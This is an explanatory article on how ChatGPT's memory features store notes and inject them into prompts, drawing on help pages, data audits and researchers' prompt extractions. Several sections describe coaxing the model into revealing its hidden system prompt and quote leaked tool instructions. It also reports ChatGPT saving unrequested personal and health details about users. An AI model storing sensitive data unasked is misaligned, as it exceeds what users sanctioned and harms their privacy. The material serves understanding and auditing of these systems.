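# How ChatGPT's saved memories and chat-history referencing are injected into prompts

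## What does it mean for ChatGPT to remember someone?

ChatGPT is OpenAI's chatbot, built on large language models, which are programs that write by predicting one word after another. It has had a memory feature since 2024. With memory on, a user who mentions in March that she is vegetarian may get meatless recipes in a new chat in June without repeating herself. This works because OpenAI's software saved a note about her diet, or derived one from her old chats, and added it to the model's prompt along with her question. The model itself learned nothing about her between the two chats.

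### The model and the text it reads

A language model consists largely of weights, the numbers that determine which word it predicts next. OpenAI's help page *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* explains that training adjusts these numbers slightly, over millions of sentences, and that the model then uses them to write its replies. Typing a fact into a chat does not change them. In *Training is not the same as chatting*, the software developer Simon Willison (2024) suggests thinking of the model as a stateless function that takes in text, returns a continuation, and keeps nothing from the exchange. He notes that a trained model can remain unchanged for months or even years, and quotes an engineer at Anthropic who describes a single fixed file running on tens of thousands of identical servers. The engineer was talking about Anthropic's own model, Claude, so this is only indirect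 evidence about ChatGPT. But it shows why the weights would be an odd place to store one person's diet, since other people's chats use the same weights.

The model can still follow a conversation because the software resends the earlier messages with each new one. In its documentation for developers who build on its models, OpenAI describes each request as "independent and stateless", so the developer has to supply the previous turns. Its example is a knock-knock joke, whose last line makes no sense without the first. OpenAI can also store the transcript for the developer, but it still charges for all the earlier text as input at every turn, which is consistent with the model rereading it each time. This documentation covers the programming interface, not the ChatGPT app, but Willison describes the app in the same way.

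The context window is all the text the model can read when it produces a reply, including text the user never sees. Developers also use the term for the limit on how much text fits, which they count in tokens, or fragments of words. OpenAI gives a limit of 128,000 tokens for the August 2024 version of its GPT-4o model. By Willison's rule of thumb, a token is about three quarters of a word, so the input and the reply together can be about 96,000 words long.

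"Remembering" can therefore mean retaining something within a chat or carrying it into a new one. If a user writes "I'm vegetarian" and asks for a recipe ten minutes later in the same chat, her sentence is still in the transcript, word for word, and the model reads it again, unless the chat has grown too long for the context window. A new chat starts with an empty transcript, so her sentence can affect the answer only if the software adds something about it. Text about the user that she did not type in that chat is called injected context. ChatGPT remembers across chats by producing, storing and injecting such text.

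In 2024, Willison wrote that every new chat starts from scratch. Willison (2025), in *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier*, retracted this for paying users, because ChatGPT had begun to behave as if it recalled their earlier conversations. His description of the model as a function still holds, because the model keeps nothing between calls. The first call of a new chat now has a longer input.

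Kiran Garimella examined many users' memory entries for *What does ChatGPT remember about you*. He points out that a chat history is a sprawl of code snippets, recipes and half-finished questions, whereas memory is orderly, lasts, and is reused across chats, so the text it adds to prompts is more than a second copy of the chats. Most of the entries he read were mundane, but he argues that the small fraction that were not matter because ChatGPT keeps using them.

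### What the window holds, and in what order

OpenAI has published little about the layout of ChatGPT's context window. Most of what outsiders know comes from prompt extraction, which means getting the model to repeat the text in that window. In spring 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger asked o3, then one of OpenAI's reasoning models, to outline everything above his own messages. *How ChatGPT Remembers You*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, reproduces an outline that gives the current date as 30 April 2025.

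The system prompt is the set of instructions and data that OpenAI's software places before the user's first message. It began with a sentence identifying the model as ChatGPT, followed by the date its training knowledge ends, the current date, and rules on tone and browsing. Descriptions of seven tools came next, including web search, a Python interpreter and an image generator.

A tool is a function outside the model, with a description of what it does and how to address it. To call a tool, the model writes a message in a set format to the function instead of to the user. The software recognises the address, runs the function, and can then put the result into the context window for the model to read. ChatGPT creates saved memories, the short notes that a user can view and delete in settings, by calling a tool named bio.

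After the tools, the outline listed some rules on how the model separates its reasoning from its visible reply, and further instructions such as checking recent news and using tables sparingly. The text about Rehberger came last, just before the conversation. It started with his saved memories, under the heading Model Set Context, followed by notes from his past chats and data about his account and device.

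An extraction from February 2024, more than a year earlier, shows the same order. In *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, Willison got the model to print its description of the bio tool. According to that description, anything the model notes down will appear in the model set context "below" in later conversations, so the memories came after the tool descriptions then too.

Custom instructions, the standing directions a user writes in settings about herself and how ChatGPT should respond, are harder to place in the prompt. Rehberger had not set any, so his outline shows no slot for them. Willison's *Prompt injected OpenAI's new Custom Instructions to see how it is implemented* reports an older extraction, obtained by swyx, of the text OpenAI used to introduce them to the model in July 2023. In it, OpenAI presents the user's words as a profile that accompanies every conversation, warns the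 model that the profile is irrelevant to 99% of requests, and asks it to consider quietly whether the current request is related. The table puts custom instructions before the memories, but neither extraction shows whether that order is correct.

| Part of the context window | Who writes it | Evidence for its place |
|---|---|---|
| Opening of the system prompt | OpenAI | Extraction by Embrace The Red, spring 2025 |
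| Tool descriptions | OpenAI | The same, and an extraction of February 2024 |
| Custom instructions | The user, in settings | Wording from July 2023; exact position uncertain |
| Injected context from saved memories and past chats | The model or OpenAI's background software | Extractions of February 2024 and spring 2025 |
| The current conversation | The user and the model in turn | Extraction, spring 2025 |

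OpenAI confirms that ChatGPT can add information from past chats to new ones, but not where it places that information in the prompt. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work* compares the use of past chats to custom instructions and says that "relevant information from your past conversations may be added to new ones". The company's more recent *Memory in ChatGPT* says that ChatGPT does not search a user's history for every response, but looks for relevant context when that is likely to help. It also lists possible sources missing from the 2025 outline, such as files and connected email. The order in the table therefore most reliably describes ChatGPT in spring 2025. The software may now insert some of this text later, or only when a question calls for it.

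### How the feature grew between 2024 and 2026

On 13 February 2024, in OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024), the company announced a test with a small portion of free and Plus users, in which ChatGPT could keep notes from one chat for use in the next, either on request or by picking up details itself. (Plus is the cheaper of the two long-standing paid plans for individuals; Pro is the dearer.)

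OpenAI dates the full launch to April 2024. On 29 April, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI introduces "Memory" feature for ChatGPT Plus users*, OpenAI extended the feature to all Plus subscribers except those in Europe and Korea. Free users had it by 5 September 2024. OpenAI's update of that date also mentions a notice that appears whenever ChatGPT updates a memory, though Willison had already described such a notice in May.

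On 10 April 2025 OpenAI added chat-history referencing, which lets ChatGPT draw on past conversations that were not saved as memories. Plus and Pro subscribers got it first. On 3 June 2025 OpenAI began giving free users what it called a lightweight version, which draws only on recent conversations.

According to its release notes, OpenAI (2026) began rolling out a new system on 4 June 2026 that automatically updates memories from many past conversations and shows the user an editable summary of them. OpenAI also promises Plus and Pro users twice the earlier memory capacity and lets them return to the older list of saved notes. It calls the background process dreaming, and in *Dreaming* it describes the chat-history feature of April 2025 as the first version.

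Over these two years, ChatGPT's memory writing moved out of the conversation. In 2024, ChatGPT wrote saved memories during the chat, usually after a strong cue such as "remember", and by May 2024 it showed a notice on the screen when it did so. Dreaming runs in the background and needs no cue, so users can no longer rely on what they saw during a chat to know what ChatGPT has retained.

### Custom instructions, memory and training

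Custom instructions and memories both end up in the context window, but they differ in who writes them. A user types her own custom instructions, so she knows their exact wording. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions* gives a limit of 1,500 characters on the Free and Go plans and 5,000 on the others. ChatGPT composes memories from what she says while using it for other things, in wording she may never have seen. OpenAI blurs this distinction slightly by listing custom instructions among the sources that memory can use, but it also says the two are different.

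Training on user chats is a separate process, and it does change the model's weights. OpenAI may collect conversations, take steps to reduce the personal information in them, and train its models on the result. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, it does this with chats from personal accounts unless the user opts out. The switch, labeled "Improve the model for everyone", is under Data Controls, separate from the memory settings. According to OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on*, it is on by default for Free, Plus and Pro users in personal workspaces, and switching it off keeps only new conversations out of training. If a user who has opted out rates a reply with a thumbs up or down, OpenAI may still train on the whole conversation around it. OpenAI does not train on business customers' conversations by default.

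The two settings work independently, so a person can have memory on and training off. She then gets her vegetarian recipes, but OpenAI doesn't train future models on her chats unless she sends feedback. With memory off and training on, ChatGPT starts each new chat without remembered details about her, and OpenAI may still use what she wrote to train a later model. The one overlap is that when "Improve the model for everyone" is on, OpenAI may train on her memories as well as her chats.

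Training may partly explain why ChatGPT knows something about a user who is a public figure. OpenAI says that its models don't keep copies of their training data, but it acknowledges on the same help page that replies may include personal information about people who appear many times on the public internet. If ChatGPT repeats in June a remark that a private person made in March, memory is a much more likely cause than training. A training run changes the model for everyone, and the weights don't change between runs.

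### Where the evidence comes from

Claims about ChatGPT's memory rest on OpenAI's own pages, on exported data or on prompt extraction, and these deserve different kinds of trust.

OpenAI's pages are the best authority on which features exist, when they arrived and what a setting is supposed to do. But they give few details of format, and OpenAI revises them often. They can also be inconsistent. On its custom-instructions page, OpenAI says that a change takes effect at once in all chats, including existing ones, but further down it says that updates show only in future conversations. This leaves it unclear whether the software rebuilds the prompt in the middle of a chat.

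A data export is a ZIP archive of conversations and account data that a user can request from OpenAI. It is useful evidence because OpenAI's systems produce it from stored records, without a model having to retype them. OpenAI confirms that it contains custom instructions. But the archive includes only what OpenAI stored and chose to hand over, which may not be the full context window behind each reply. The model may therefore have read a note that is missing from the file. Finding a note in the file also doesn't establish that it affected a given answer.

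Prompt extraction gives the most direct view of the injected text, since the model is repeating what is in its prompt. It is also the easiest method to get wrong, because the model produces the copy by predicting words, as it does with any other reply. Rehberger's outline included "3 memory-wipe events" under Model Set Context. These do not exist, and he concluded that the model had inferred them from recent chats in which he had discussed memory. At other times, the model listed items from later sections as saved memories. He repeated his work on a second account because of these errors, but still warned that some details might be wrong.

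Agreement between users' extracted text is useful evidence, but weaker than it may seem. Willison obtained much the same sections as Rehberger in May 2025, but his request named the section headings, so their appearance in the answer proves little. Details that the request did not supply are stronger evidence, such as the statement that his account was 237 weeks old, which a user can check. The same answer also said he was active on two days out of the last one, which is impossible. The error could be in OpenAI's counting or in the model's copying, and the extracted text alone cannot show which.

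## How does a saved memory get written and put back into the prompt?

Suppose a user tells ChatGPT in March, "Remember that I'm vegetarian when you suggest recipes." In June she opens a new chat and asks what to cook for six guests. The example is constructed, but it follows steps that users and researchers observed in 2024 and 2025:

1. Her message enters the context window, below a system prompt that already contains the description of the bio tool.
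2. The model treats the sentence as worth keeping and writes a short message addressed to bio, such as "User is vegetarian."
3. OpenAI's software stores this note in her account, outside the chat, and returns a confirmation to the model.
4. A notice reading "Memory updated" appears in the chat, and the model answers her.
5. In June, the software puts the note into the prompt of the new chat, under the heading Model Set Context, as a dated line: perhaps "[2025-03-14] User is vegetarian." The model reads this line before her question and can leave out the roast chicken.

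### The evidence for each step

Exported data give the firmest evidence of how a memory is written. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied chat records that 80 ChatGPT users had obtained from OpenAI under the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, and then donated. Each write appears in the data as a chain of linked records: the user's message, the model's message to bio, and the tool's reply, which contains the words "model set context updated". The researchers could therefore search for that phrase and follow the links back to the message that had set off the write. They found 2,050 writes across 65 of the 80 accounts. The phrase also supports the extracted prompts, from which outsiders knew the name Model Set Context. OpenAI's stored records contain the same words, which makes it less likely that the model garbled or invented the name during extraction.

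In spring 2025, the software engineer Eric Hayes tried almost the same request as the one above, as he describes in *How ChatGPT Memory Works*. He asked ChatGPT to remember that he was a vegetarian when recommending recipes. The app displayed "Updated saved memory" and added the entry "Is a vegetarian" to his list in settings, leaving out the part about recipes. A saved memory is a paraphrase that can be broader than the user's request, so a later chat gets the fact without the user's indication of when it matters.

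The on-screen "Memory updated" notice is the user's main chance to catch a change to saved memory. In the 2024 Embrace The Red post *ChatGPT*, Rehberger found that clicking the notice showed what had changed. He also found that a user could trigger the memory tool without knowing about it, just by writing "Please remember that I like cookies."

OpenAI confirms that a saved memory exists apart from the chat it came from, and that deleting the chat does not automatically delete the memory. OpenAI also said in its 2024 announcement that memories "aren't linked to specific conversations". That seems to describe the list in settings, because exported chats do show which message led to which memory write, as long as the conversation still exists.

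In 2024, Rehberger saw a date beside every injected memory, but it did not match the day he had added the memory. He doubted that the model was making the dates up, because they appeared consistently, but he did not settle what they meant. The settings page does not show these dates, so *ChatGPT has memory now*, a blog post by the software company Descript, recommends asking ChatGPT for them to learn how far back its memories go. Given the mismatch Rehberger found, the answer may be wrong even if the model copies the date correctly.

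### The instructions for bio

The tool description that Willison extracted in February 2024 was three sentences long. It introduced bio as a way to keep information across conversations, included the instruction to "write whatever information you want to remember", and described where the note would later appear. It had no rules about what to save or how to handle sensitive information. But when OpenAI announced the feature that month, it promised to steer ChatGPT away from remembering sensitive information, such as health details, unless the user asked. If that steering was already in effect, it came from the model's training or another part of the software.

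By spring 2025 the description included two prohibitions in capital letters, which Hayes quotes. The first was "DO NOT USE THE BIO TOOL TO SAVE SENSITIVE INFORMATION", followed by a list that covered race, ethnicity, religion, sexual orientation, politics, sex life, criminal history, diagnoses and prescriptions, and trade union membership. The second banned saving short-term information, which OpenAI defined broadly enough to include the user's interests, current projects and wishes.

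Hayes's tests fit the second rule fairly well. ChatGPT saved "I'm a software engineer" but did not save "I'm a climber" until he put "Remember that" in front. He wondered whether this was because his job was more useful to know than his hobby, or because some limit on recent saves had applied. The rule is a simpler explanation, since climbing looks like an interest and a profession does not. But he ran only a few trials, and the model does not follow its instructions perfectly.

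*GPT-5 System Prompt*, Dejan's repost of an extracted prompt dated 7 August 2025, contains a much longer version of several hundred words. The model must write to bio in plain text, because the user sees the full message, and nearly every message must begin with "User", the user's name, or "Forget". Hayes's entry from the spring had no grammatical subject, so the style of the notes probably changed as well.

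In this version there are two grounds for saving something:

- **The user asks.** The model must then always call bio, even if the fact is trivial or already stored. If it can't tell whether the user is asking, it must check with her. It must also call the tool before writing "got it" or "I'll remember that", which should prevent it from claiming to have saved something it hasn't.
- **The information will last.** The model should consider saving facts that are likely to hold for months or years and to change its answers in similar situations.

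A vegetarian diet qualifies on the second ground even if the user mentions it only in passing. The model should otherwise leave out details that are overly personal, short-lived, random or redundant, and anything from text the user only wants translated or rewritten.

The rule on sensitive information also became more precise. The model may not record that a user "is LGBTQ+" unless she clearly requests it, but it may record that she often engages with LGBTQ+ advocacy content. Separating a personal attribute from behaviour that suggests it makes the rule easier for the model to apply, but it also allows notes that reveal nearly as much. Hobbies, which the spring wording appeared to exclude, are now one of OpenAI's examples of a good entry. An explicit request overrides all of these restrictions.

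Users ask ChatGPT to remember something less often than OpenAI's talk of strong cues suggests. Dash and colleagues found an explicit request behind only 84 of their 2,050 memory writes, about 4%. They detected requests by searching for words such as "remember", "store" and "forget", so they will have missed some unusual phrasings, but hardly enough to reverse the result. More often, the user happened to mention something and the model treated it as useful.

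That judgement depends on the model as well as the tool description, so two models with identical instructions could save different things. According to its *ChatGPT release notes*, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025 partly by "optimizing when it saves memories".

### Whether bio and Model Set Context survive

The later prompts in circulation are mostly reposts, and some may not be genuine. TechBriefly's *GPT 5 system prompt leak reveals new rules* (2025) reports that users of the forum Hacker News questioned the authenticity of the leaked GPT-5 prompt and suggested it might be a decoy. Besides Dejan's copy, there is one from the marketing site God of Prompt (*ChatGPT System Prompt*) and two that a user called Zei33 uploaded to the code-sharing site GitHub in June 2026 (*ChatGPT 5 System Prompt C* and *ChatGPT 4o System Prompt*). The dates inside Zei33's two prompts, however, are from September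 2025.

| Date inside the prompt | Model | What the copy contains | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 | Full bio instructions, with a reference to the "Model Set Context message" | Dejan |
| 24 August 2025 | GPT-5 | An entry for bio, marked as disabled | God of Prompt |
| 27 September 2025 | GPT-4o | Bio instructions that open in the same words as Dejan's | Zei33 |
| 29 September 2025 | GPT-5 | An entry for bio in the list of tools | Zei33 |

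The matching wording in the first and third rows is some evidence that the copies are accurate, although people who repost prompts may copy from one another. The software probably inserts the disabled entry when memory is off for an account or a chat. If so, the entry isn't evidence that OpenAI was removing the tool. Both September copies are later than that entry.

The evidence for the heading is weaker. Dejan's copy refers to Model Set Context, which shows that OpenAI still used the name, but it ends after the tool descriptions and doesn't include the section itself or any memories. The instructions placed the notes in the model set context "below" in February 2024, but in a "message" of that name in August 2025. OpenAI may have moved the memories out of the main system prompt into a separate message, or the writer of the instructions may have just chosen another word.

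There is little evidence from after September 2025. The public collection *System Prompts Leaks* lists a system message for GPT-5.3 Instant, a later model, and its summary of that message mentions personalisation and tool usage but not bio or Model Set Context. OpenAI's help page of October 2026 still describes the list of saved memories, now as a "legacy" option. Something must therefore still write to that list for the people who use it, but OpenAI does not document whether bio still does this.

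### Updates, deletions and contradictions

Because the August 2025 instructions require plain text, the model cannot refer to an entry by number. To delete an entry, it writes a sentence such as "Forget that the user is shopping for an oven", staying as close as possible to the user's request. To change one, it writes the new information. Some other part of OpenAI's software then has to match the sentence to a stored entry.

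OpenAI has not described how the system uses a new message to update the saved notes. Hayes offers his own approximation, in which a second call to a language model would receive the message and the existing notes, then return either a revised set of facts or a refusal. ChatGPT told him that the system used a "contradiction flag" and embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning and let software find similar texts. But a model's descriptions of the software around it are unreliable, and Hayes notes that the system could work without embeddings.

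His tests of the system's behavior are more informative. When he repeatedly told ChatGPT that he was a software engineer, it did not store the identical fact again. But when he asked it to remember 17 variants, such as developer, programmer, coder and web developer, it saved every one. The duplicate check evidently caught exact repeats but not different words for much the same thing. Under the August 2025 wording, the model is supposed to avoid redundant information, but also to call the tool whenever the user asks, even for something it has already stored. A user who often says "remember" can still end up with several versions of one fact, unless the software merges them.

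Contradictions gave a similar result. Hayes asked ChatGPT to remember both that he was a software engineer and that he was not one. It refused, saying it could keep only one version of a fact at a time. Contradictions between real entries are usually less direct. Thurrott's *OpenAI is improving how ChatGPT's memory works* quotes a June 2026 FAQ in which OpenAI admits that saved memories could conflict, such as "I'm training for a marathon" and "I sprained my ankle". To see the conflict, a reader has to know how a sprained ankle affects a training plan and which note came first.

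The vegetarian could run into the same problem. If she starts eating fish and tells ChatGPT, the model might send bio the note "User eats fish but not meat." If the software doesn't connect this note with the older entry, her next chat would begin with both, and the model would have to choose which to follow. The dates might help if they recorded when she said each thing.

### Capacity and priority

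OpenAI says saved memories have a storage limit but doesn't give its size in entries, words or tokens. It didn't name a unit when the limit doubled in June 2026 either. It says there is no separate storage limit for what ChatGPT can reference through chat history.

Hayes suspects that the limit has more to do with the context window than with storage. The 65 people in Dash and colleagues' data with at least one write averaged about 32 each. If every write produced a ten-word note, the list would take up about 430 tokens by Willison's rule of thumb, or a third of one percent of GPT-4o's 128,000-token limit. Heavy users will have longer lists, but space alone seems a weak reason for a tight cap. Cost is a better reason, because the model has to process the notes again in every chat, for hundreds of millions of users. A long list may also distract the model with irrelevant facts.

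According to Descript, when the memory list was full, ChatGPT also could not edit or remove memories until the user freed some space. This is one company's observation, and OpenAI may have changed the behaviour since. If Descript was right, a user with a full list could not correct an outdated note just by telling ChatGPT about the change, because she first had to delete something in settings.

On 15 October 2025, OpenAI announced automatic management of saved memories, initially for Plus and Pro users on the web. ChatGPT now kept the most relevant memories "top of mind" and moved others to the background, so that fewer users would reach the "memory full" state. The ranking depended on factors including how recent a detail was and how often the user talked about the topic. Users could see which memories had priority, change their ranking, restore earlier versions, or turn off automatic management.

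OpenAI did not explain what happens to a note in the background. The note stays in the account, where the user can promote it again, yet moving it is supposed to keep the list from filling up. This is most easily explained if the limit applies to the notes that go into the prompt, and background notes are normally left out. That is an inference from a release note, and nobody has confirmed it by extracting the prompt.

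### Does every note reach the prompt?

For the first year and a half, the software probably injected the whole list of saved memories into every chat. According to the tool description from February 2024, what the model wrote would appear in future conversations, with no condition about relevance. In the extractions from 2024 and 2025, the memories appeared together in one block. Hayes also describes the software as adding the user's facts to the system prompt with every message, but he does so while sketching how one might rebuild the feature. On its help page about the two memory settings, OpenAI still advises people to use saved memories for anything they want ChatGPT "to always keep in mind", and gives dietary preferences as an example.

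The evidence that ChatGPT selects which saved memories to include is newer. It consists of the priority system of October 2025 and a statement on OpenAI's current help page that ChatGPT "decides which available information is relevant to a response". The statement covers past chats, files and connected apps as well as saved memories, so it may describe a filter on only those other sources. A reply in the forum thread *How Does ChatGPT Decide Which Memories to Retrieve?* cites the same factors of recency and frequency from OpenAI's help article, and adds only that age alone probably doesn't make an older memory unavailable.

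A user could check whether all her saved memories reach the prompt by comparing the list in her settings with what the model repeats from its prompt. A missing line would suggest that only some memories are included, but it might also be a copying error, like the memory-wipe events that Rehberger's model invented. She would need to try several times, preferably with some background notes containing odd details the model couldn't guess. A recipe without meat would prove little, because the information about her diet could have come from a saved memory, notes from past chats, or her custom instructions.

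### Why saved memories go stale

The basic reason saved memories could become outdated, as OpenAI acknowledged in June 2026, is that the model wrote and changed them only during a chat, when something prompted it to call bio. Nothing reread the list between chats, so a note that was true in March stayed in the prompt in June, in the same words, unless the user or the model had changed or deleted it.

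Saved memories can become outdated. In OpenAI's example, someone visiting Singapore asks ChatGPT for a dinner recommendation, then flies home and later finds that it still recommends restaurants in Singapore. Travellers seldom tell a chatbot that their trip has ended, so the model gets no cue to correct the memory. Similarly, if a user whose saved memory says she is vegetarian goes back to eating meat and asks for a chicken recipe, the model can give her one without updating that memory.

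The rule against saving short-lived facts kept out some notes that would soon have expired, but an explicit request overrode it. Under the August 2025 instructions, if a user wrote "Remember I'm travelling to Singapore in July", the model had to save it, even though the note would be out of date in August.

Automatic prioritisation did not solve this either, because it ranks notes by how recent they are and how often the topic comes up, not by whether they are still true. It would tend to push an old trip into the background once the user stopped discussing travel, but an outdated note about diet could stay near the top of the list if the user discussed food every day.

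Dreaming can update a memory of a trip from planned to past, even if nothing in the chat prompts the change. If users go back to the older list, its notes "are kept until you delete them", according to OpenAI.

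## What does ChatGPT choose to save about people?

Most saved memories are mundane, such as the user's programming language or a preference for short answers. But some are about an illness, a debt or a fear, and users have seldom asked ChatGPT to save these. The evidence comes mainly from two audits of chat records that users donated. Dash and colleagues did the smaller and more careful audit.

### The people behind the 2,050 entries

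The memory study's 80 participants belong to a larger group of 300, whose records Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) gathered for *Bowling with ChatGPT*. They recruited donors between July 2025 and January 2026 through Prolific, a website for paid research participation. Donors needed at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity, and received five dollars each. The 300 had an average of about 460 conversations each, spread over nearly two years. Of the 80, 58 were men, 27 lived in the United States, and most of the others lived in Germany, Italy, France or Spain.

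The 2,050 memory writes came from 1,058 conversations containing 22,971 user messages. Even in chats where ChatGPT saved something, only about one message in eleven led to a write. GPT-4o, which the researchers used to label the data, found personal data in 12,784 of the messages that did not lead to a write. ChatGPT apparently does not save most of the personal details that people type, though it may have already saved some of them earlier.

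These entries record what the model saved over time, which can differ from the list in a user's settings. If a user later deleted a saved note about her health, the data still includes it as long as the chat it came from exists. Notes from chats she deleted before donating her data are missing. People are probably more likely to delete embarrassing chats, so the data may understate how often ChatGPT saves sensitive information.

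### Who starts a memory

The 84 entries with a detected request came from 25 participants. The other 40 people with saved memories never visibly asked for one. Dash and colleagues describe the remaining 96% of entries as unilateral. In their example from the app, a user typed "I prefer work life balance", and ChatGPT saved "User prefers work-life balance".

The search terms behind this figure are all English, but 30 of the 65 people wrote mainly in other languages. The search would miss an Italian request such as "ricordati che sono vegetariana" ("remember that I'm vegetarian"). The non-English group sent about half the messages in one of the study's test sets. If they also accounted for half the memory writes, and asked as often as the others, the true share of writes that users requested would be nearer 8% than 4%.

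This search can miss requests and can also count messages that aren't requests. The researchers looked only at the message directly before each write, so they would miss a request made earlier in the chat. They would also miss "from now on, answer in French", which contains none of their terms. But the terms include "store" and "save", so a question about a grocery store or how to save money would match. The paper reports no manual check of this step. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), a study of health privacy in ChatGPT logs, uses a looser search that accepts words with at least 80% similar spelling. That catches "remeber", but it would still miss most requests in another language.

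Still, for requests to account for half the entries, the researchers would have had to overlook more than 900 of them.

"Unilateral" is a strong word, though, because users supplied the facts that the model decided to keep. Someone who writes "I'm vegetarian, so no chicken" may be pleased that the model saved this. The records show that she didn't ask it to, but not whether she would have objected. The evidence better supports the researchers' more modest conclusion that users influence memory mainly through what they say and have little direct control over when it changes.

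### Personal, sensitive and psychological information

The researchers used GPT-4o and definitions from the GDPR to identify what the entries contained. The GDPR gives extra protection to special categories of data, including health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation. The researchers also used GPT-4o with a different set of definitions to find entries that described a person's mental states.

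| Label from GPT-4o | Entries | Users with at least one | Commonest kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data | 575 (28%) | 59 (91%) | Names, economic and social details |
| Special-category data | 151 (7%) | 35 (54%) | Health, then sexual orientation |
| Psychological information | About 1,070 (52%) | 63 (97%) | Desires, intentions, emotions |

The 28% is lower than it would be under the GDPR, which defines personal data as any information relating to an identifiable person. That definition would cover nearly every note in a named person's account. The labelling prompt used a narrower definition and gave a language preference as an example of non-personal information. The figure is best read as the share of entries with an identifying detail, such as a name or an employer.

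To check GPT-4o's labels, two of the researchers labelled 100 entries by hand, all in English. They agreed with each other 88% of the time, and with GPT-4o 74% of the time on average. The 74% is worse than it sounds, because most entries contain neither kind of data. If the true shares were 28% and 7%, a labeller who answered "no" to everything would be right about 82% of the time. The paper doesn't report whether GPT-4o tended to flag too much or too little, so the true shares could be higher or lower.

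The figures for users are even less reliable. If GPT-4o wrongly flagged one entry in a hundred as special-category data, more than a quarter of people with the average 32 entries would get at least one false label. Heavy use also raises these figures, because someone with hundreds of chats gives ChatGPT more chances to save something sensitive. An occasional user is therefore less likely than these participants to have a health note. The shares of entries depend less on how much people chat.

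Individual entries show that ChatGPT saves health information. One reads "L'utente ha l'artrite reumatoide", Italian for "The user has rheumatoid arthritis". Another records that marijuana helps the user slow down and not rush through tasks. Health made up 61% of the special-category data, which suggests roughly 90 entries, or between 4% and 5% of the total. Karnam and colleagues found that health was the most common topic among their 300 donors, at about 10% of conversations. The share may be lower in saved memories because ChatGPT is less likely to save health information, or because people ask health questions without mentioning their own condition.

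By contrast, agreement on the psychological labels was high, at 96% between the two human annotators and 93% with GPT-4o, but the category is very broad. It comes from research on theory of mind, the ability to work out what others think and feel. It includes "desires", which the prompt defined as anything a person wants, wishes or prefers, so a preference for short answers would count. Desires appeared in 781 of the roughly 1,070 psychological entries. The other 285 or so, 14% of all entries, described only other mental states. These include the more intimate entries, such as a note that the user "has been feeling lonely at times, despite having friends and family".

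Emotions of any kind appeared in 153 entries. ChatGPT saved desires and intentions more often than passing feelings, which Dash and colleagues take as a sign that it follows OpenAI's policy of keeping lasting details. Their interpretation seems right, although many of the desires may be instructions about how to write.

### Do the notes match what people said?

In the results section, the researchers describe computing the fraction of each memory's words that also appeared in the user's earlier text. The mean was 0.835, which they report in the abstract as 84% of memories being "directly grounded in user context". This figure does not mean that 84% of memories were accurate.

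The number also depends heavily on how much text the researchers compared. With only the message that led to the note, the average overlap was 47%. It rose to 63% when they added the user's earlier messages in that chat, and to 70% with earlier memories from the same chat. It reached 84% only after they added material from the user's other conversations. A longer text contains more words, so some of this increase would happen even if the extra text were irrelevant. The model had also written the earlier memories itself, so a mistaken note could count as support for a later note that repeated it.

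A second test is more informative. The researchers asked GPT-4o to judge whether each note followed from the user's history, on a five-point scale:

- For 77% of the entries, the user had stated the content directly or the note paraphrased it.
- Another 14% were reasonable inferences.
- The remaining 9% had weak support or none, which is about 185 notes.

Two researchers checked 50 of these judgments, ten at each point on the scale, and agreed with GPT-4o 93.7% of the time.

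Some of the unsupported notes were probably correct. One user uploaded a file and asked for a cover letter, and ChatGPT saved the user's name. GPT-4o rated the note as unsupported because it could not see the file. Other notes inferred more than the user had said. After "Give me bands like Nirvana", ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana." That is a reasonable guess, but the user may have been making a playlist for someone else. Comparing a note with the chat cannot establish whether it is true of the user, because even a note that matches the user's words may be wrong.

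### A breach of policy, or a broad reading of "useful"?

OpenAI has made separate statements about notes ChatGPT saves without being asked and about sensitive notes, and most of Dash and colleagues' findings are compatible with both. Their description of the personal data they found as "in contrast to OpenAI policies" is therefore too sweeping.

In help text that the researchers saved in January 2026, OpenAI described saved memories as details the user had directly told ChatGPT to remember, then added that ChatGPT may save information that might be useful "without you needing to ask". The first statement alone would be misleading, because 96% of the entries in the study fall under the second. OpenAI still introduces saved memories on its page about the two settings as details "you have explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember", which describes a small minority of those entries. Its main memory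 page now also mentions the notes that ChatGPT saves as useful context.

Saving names and jobs doesn't break the policy either, because OpenAI's promise concerns sensitive information, and its usual example is health. "Useful" is also a loose enough standard to allow ChatGPT to save many details. It saved that one user had not known what a Gantt chart was, and that another had "reverted the Senate's ability to dissolve the House in their model". The second note would have had little use after that project ended. These entries suggest a low threshold for saving, but they contain nothing sensitive.

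If the labels and the keyword search are roughly right, ChatGPT saved some special-category data without being asked. The paper does not report how many of the 151 special-category entries followed a request, but even if all 84 detected requests had concerned such data, 67 entries would remain. The numbers are less conclusive for health data, since there were only about 90 health entries, but it seems unlikely that nearly every request was about health.

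Whether this is a breach depends on what OpenAI promised. *Your Year with ChatGPT*, an OpenAI help page still online in September 2026, states that ChatGPT "is trained not to proactively remember sensitive information", such as health details, unless the user explicitly asks. Training makes a behaviour less likely but doesn't rule it out, so ChatGPT could save such details even if OpenAI trained it as described. OpenAI warns more directly on its main memory page that sensitive information "can appear in Memory if you share it", so a user who reads only the first page will expect more protection than ChatGPT provides.

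It is harder to hold OpenAI to the more detailed prohibitions, such as those on race and religion, because Dash and colleagues cite a leaked GPT-5 prompt for them, which is weaker evidence than OpenAI's own pages. The tool instructions also changed between 2024 and 2025, and the study does not separate the entries by date. Some entries may therefore have followed the instructions in force when they were saved, even if they went against OpenAI's public promise of February 2024.

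Remembering health details can be useful. Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* (2025) recounts how an interviewee named Wadsworth Kaplan asked ChatGPT which vaccinations she needed for a trip. A nurse had suggested four. ChatGPT recommended a fifth based on lab results Wadsworth Kaplan had uploaded earlier, and the nurse agreed. It is unclear from the story whether a saved memory was involved, but a strict ban on remembering health details could prevent this kind of help. OpenAI has since built a separate product for this use, ChatGPT Health. According to OpenAI's *Health privacy policy*, it has its own memory and can also draw on the memories saved in a user's main account.

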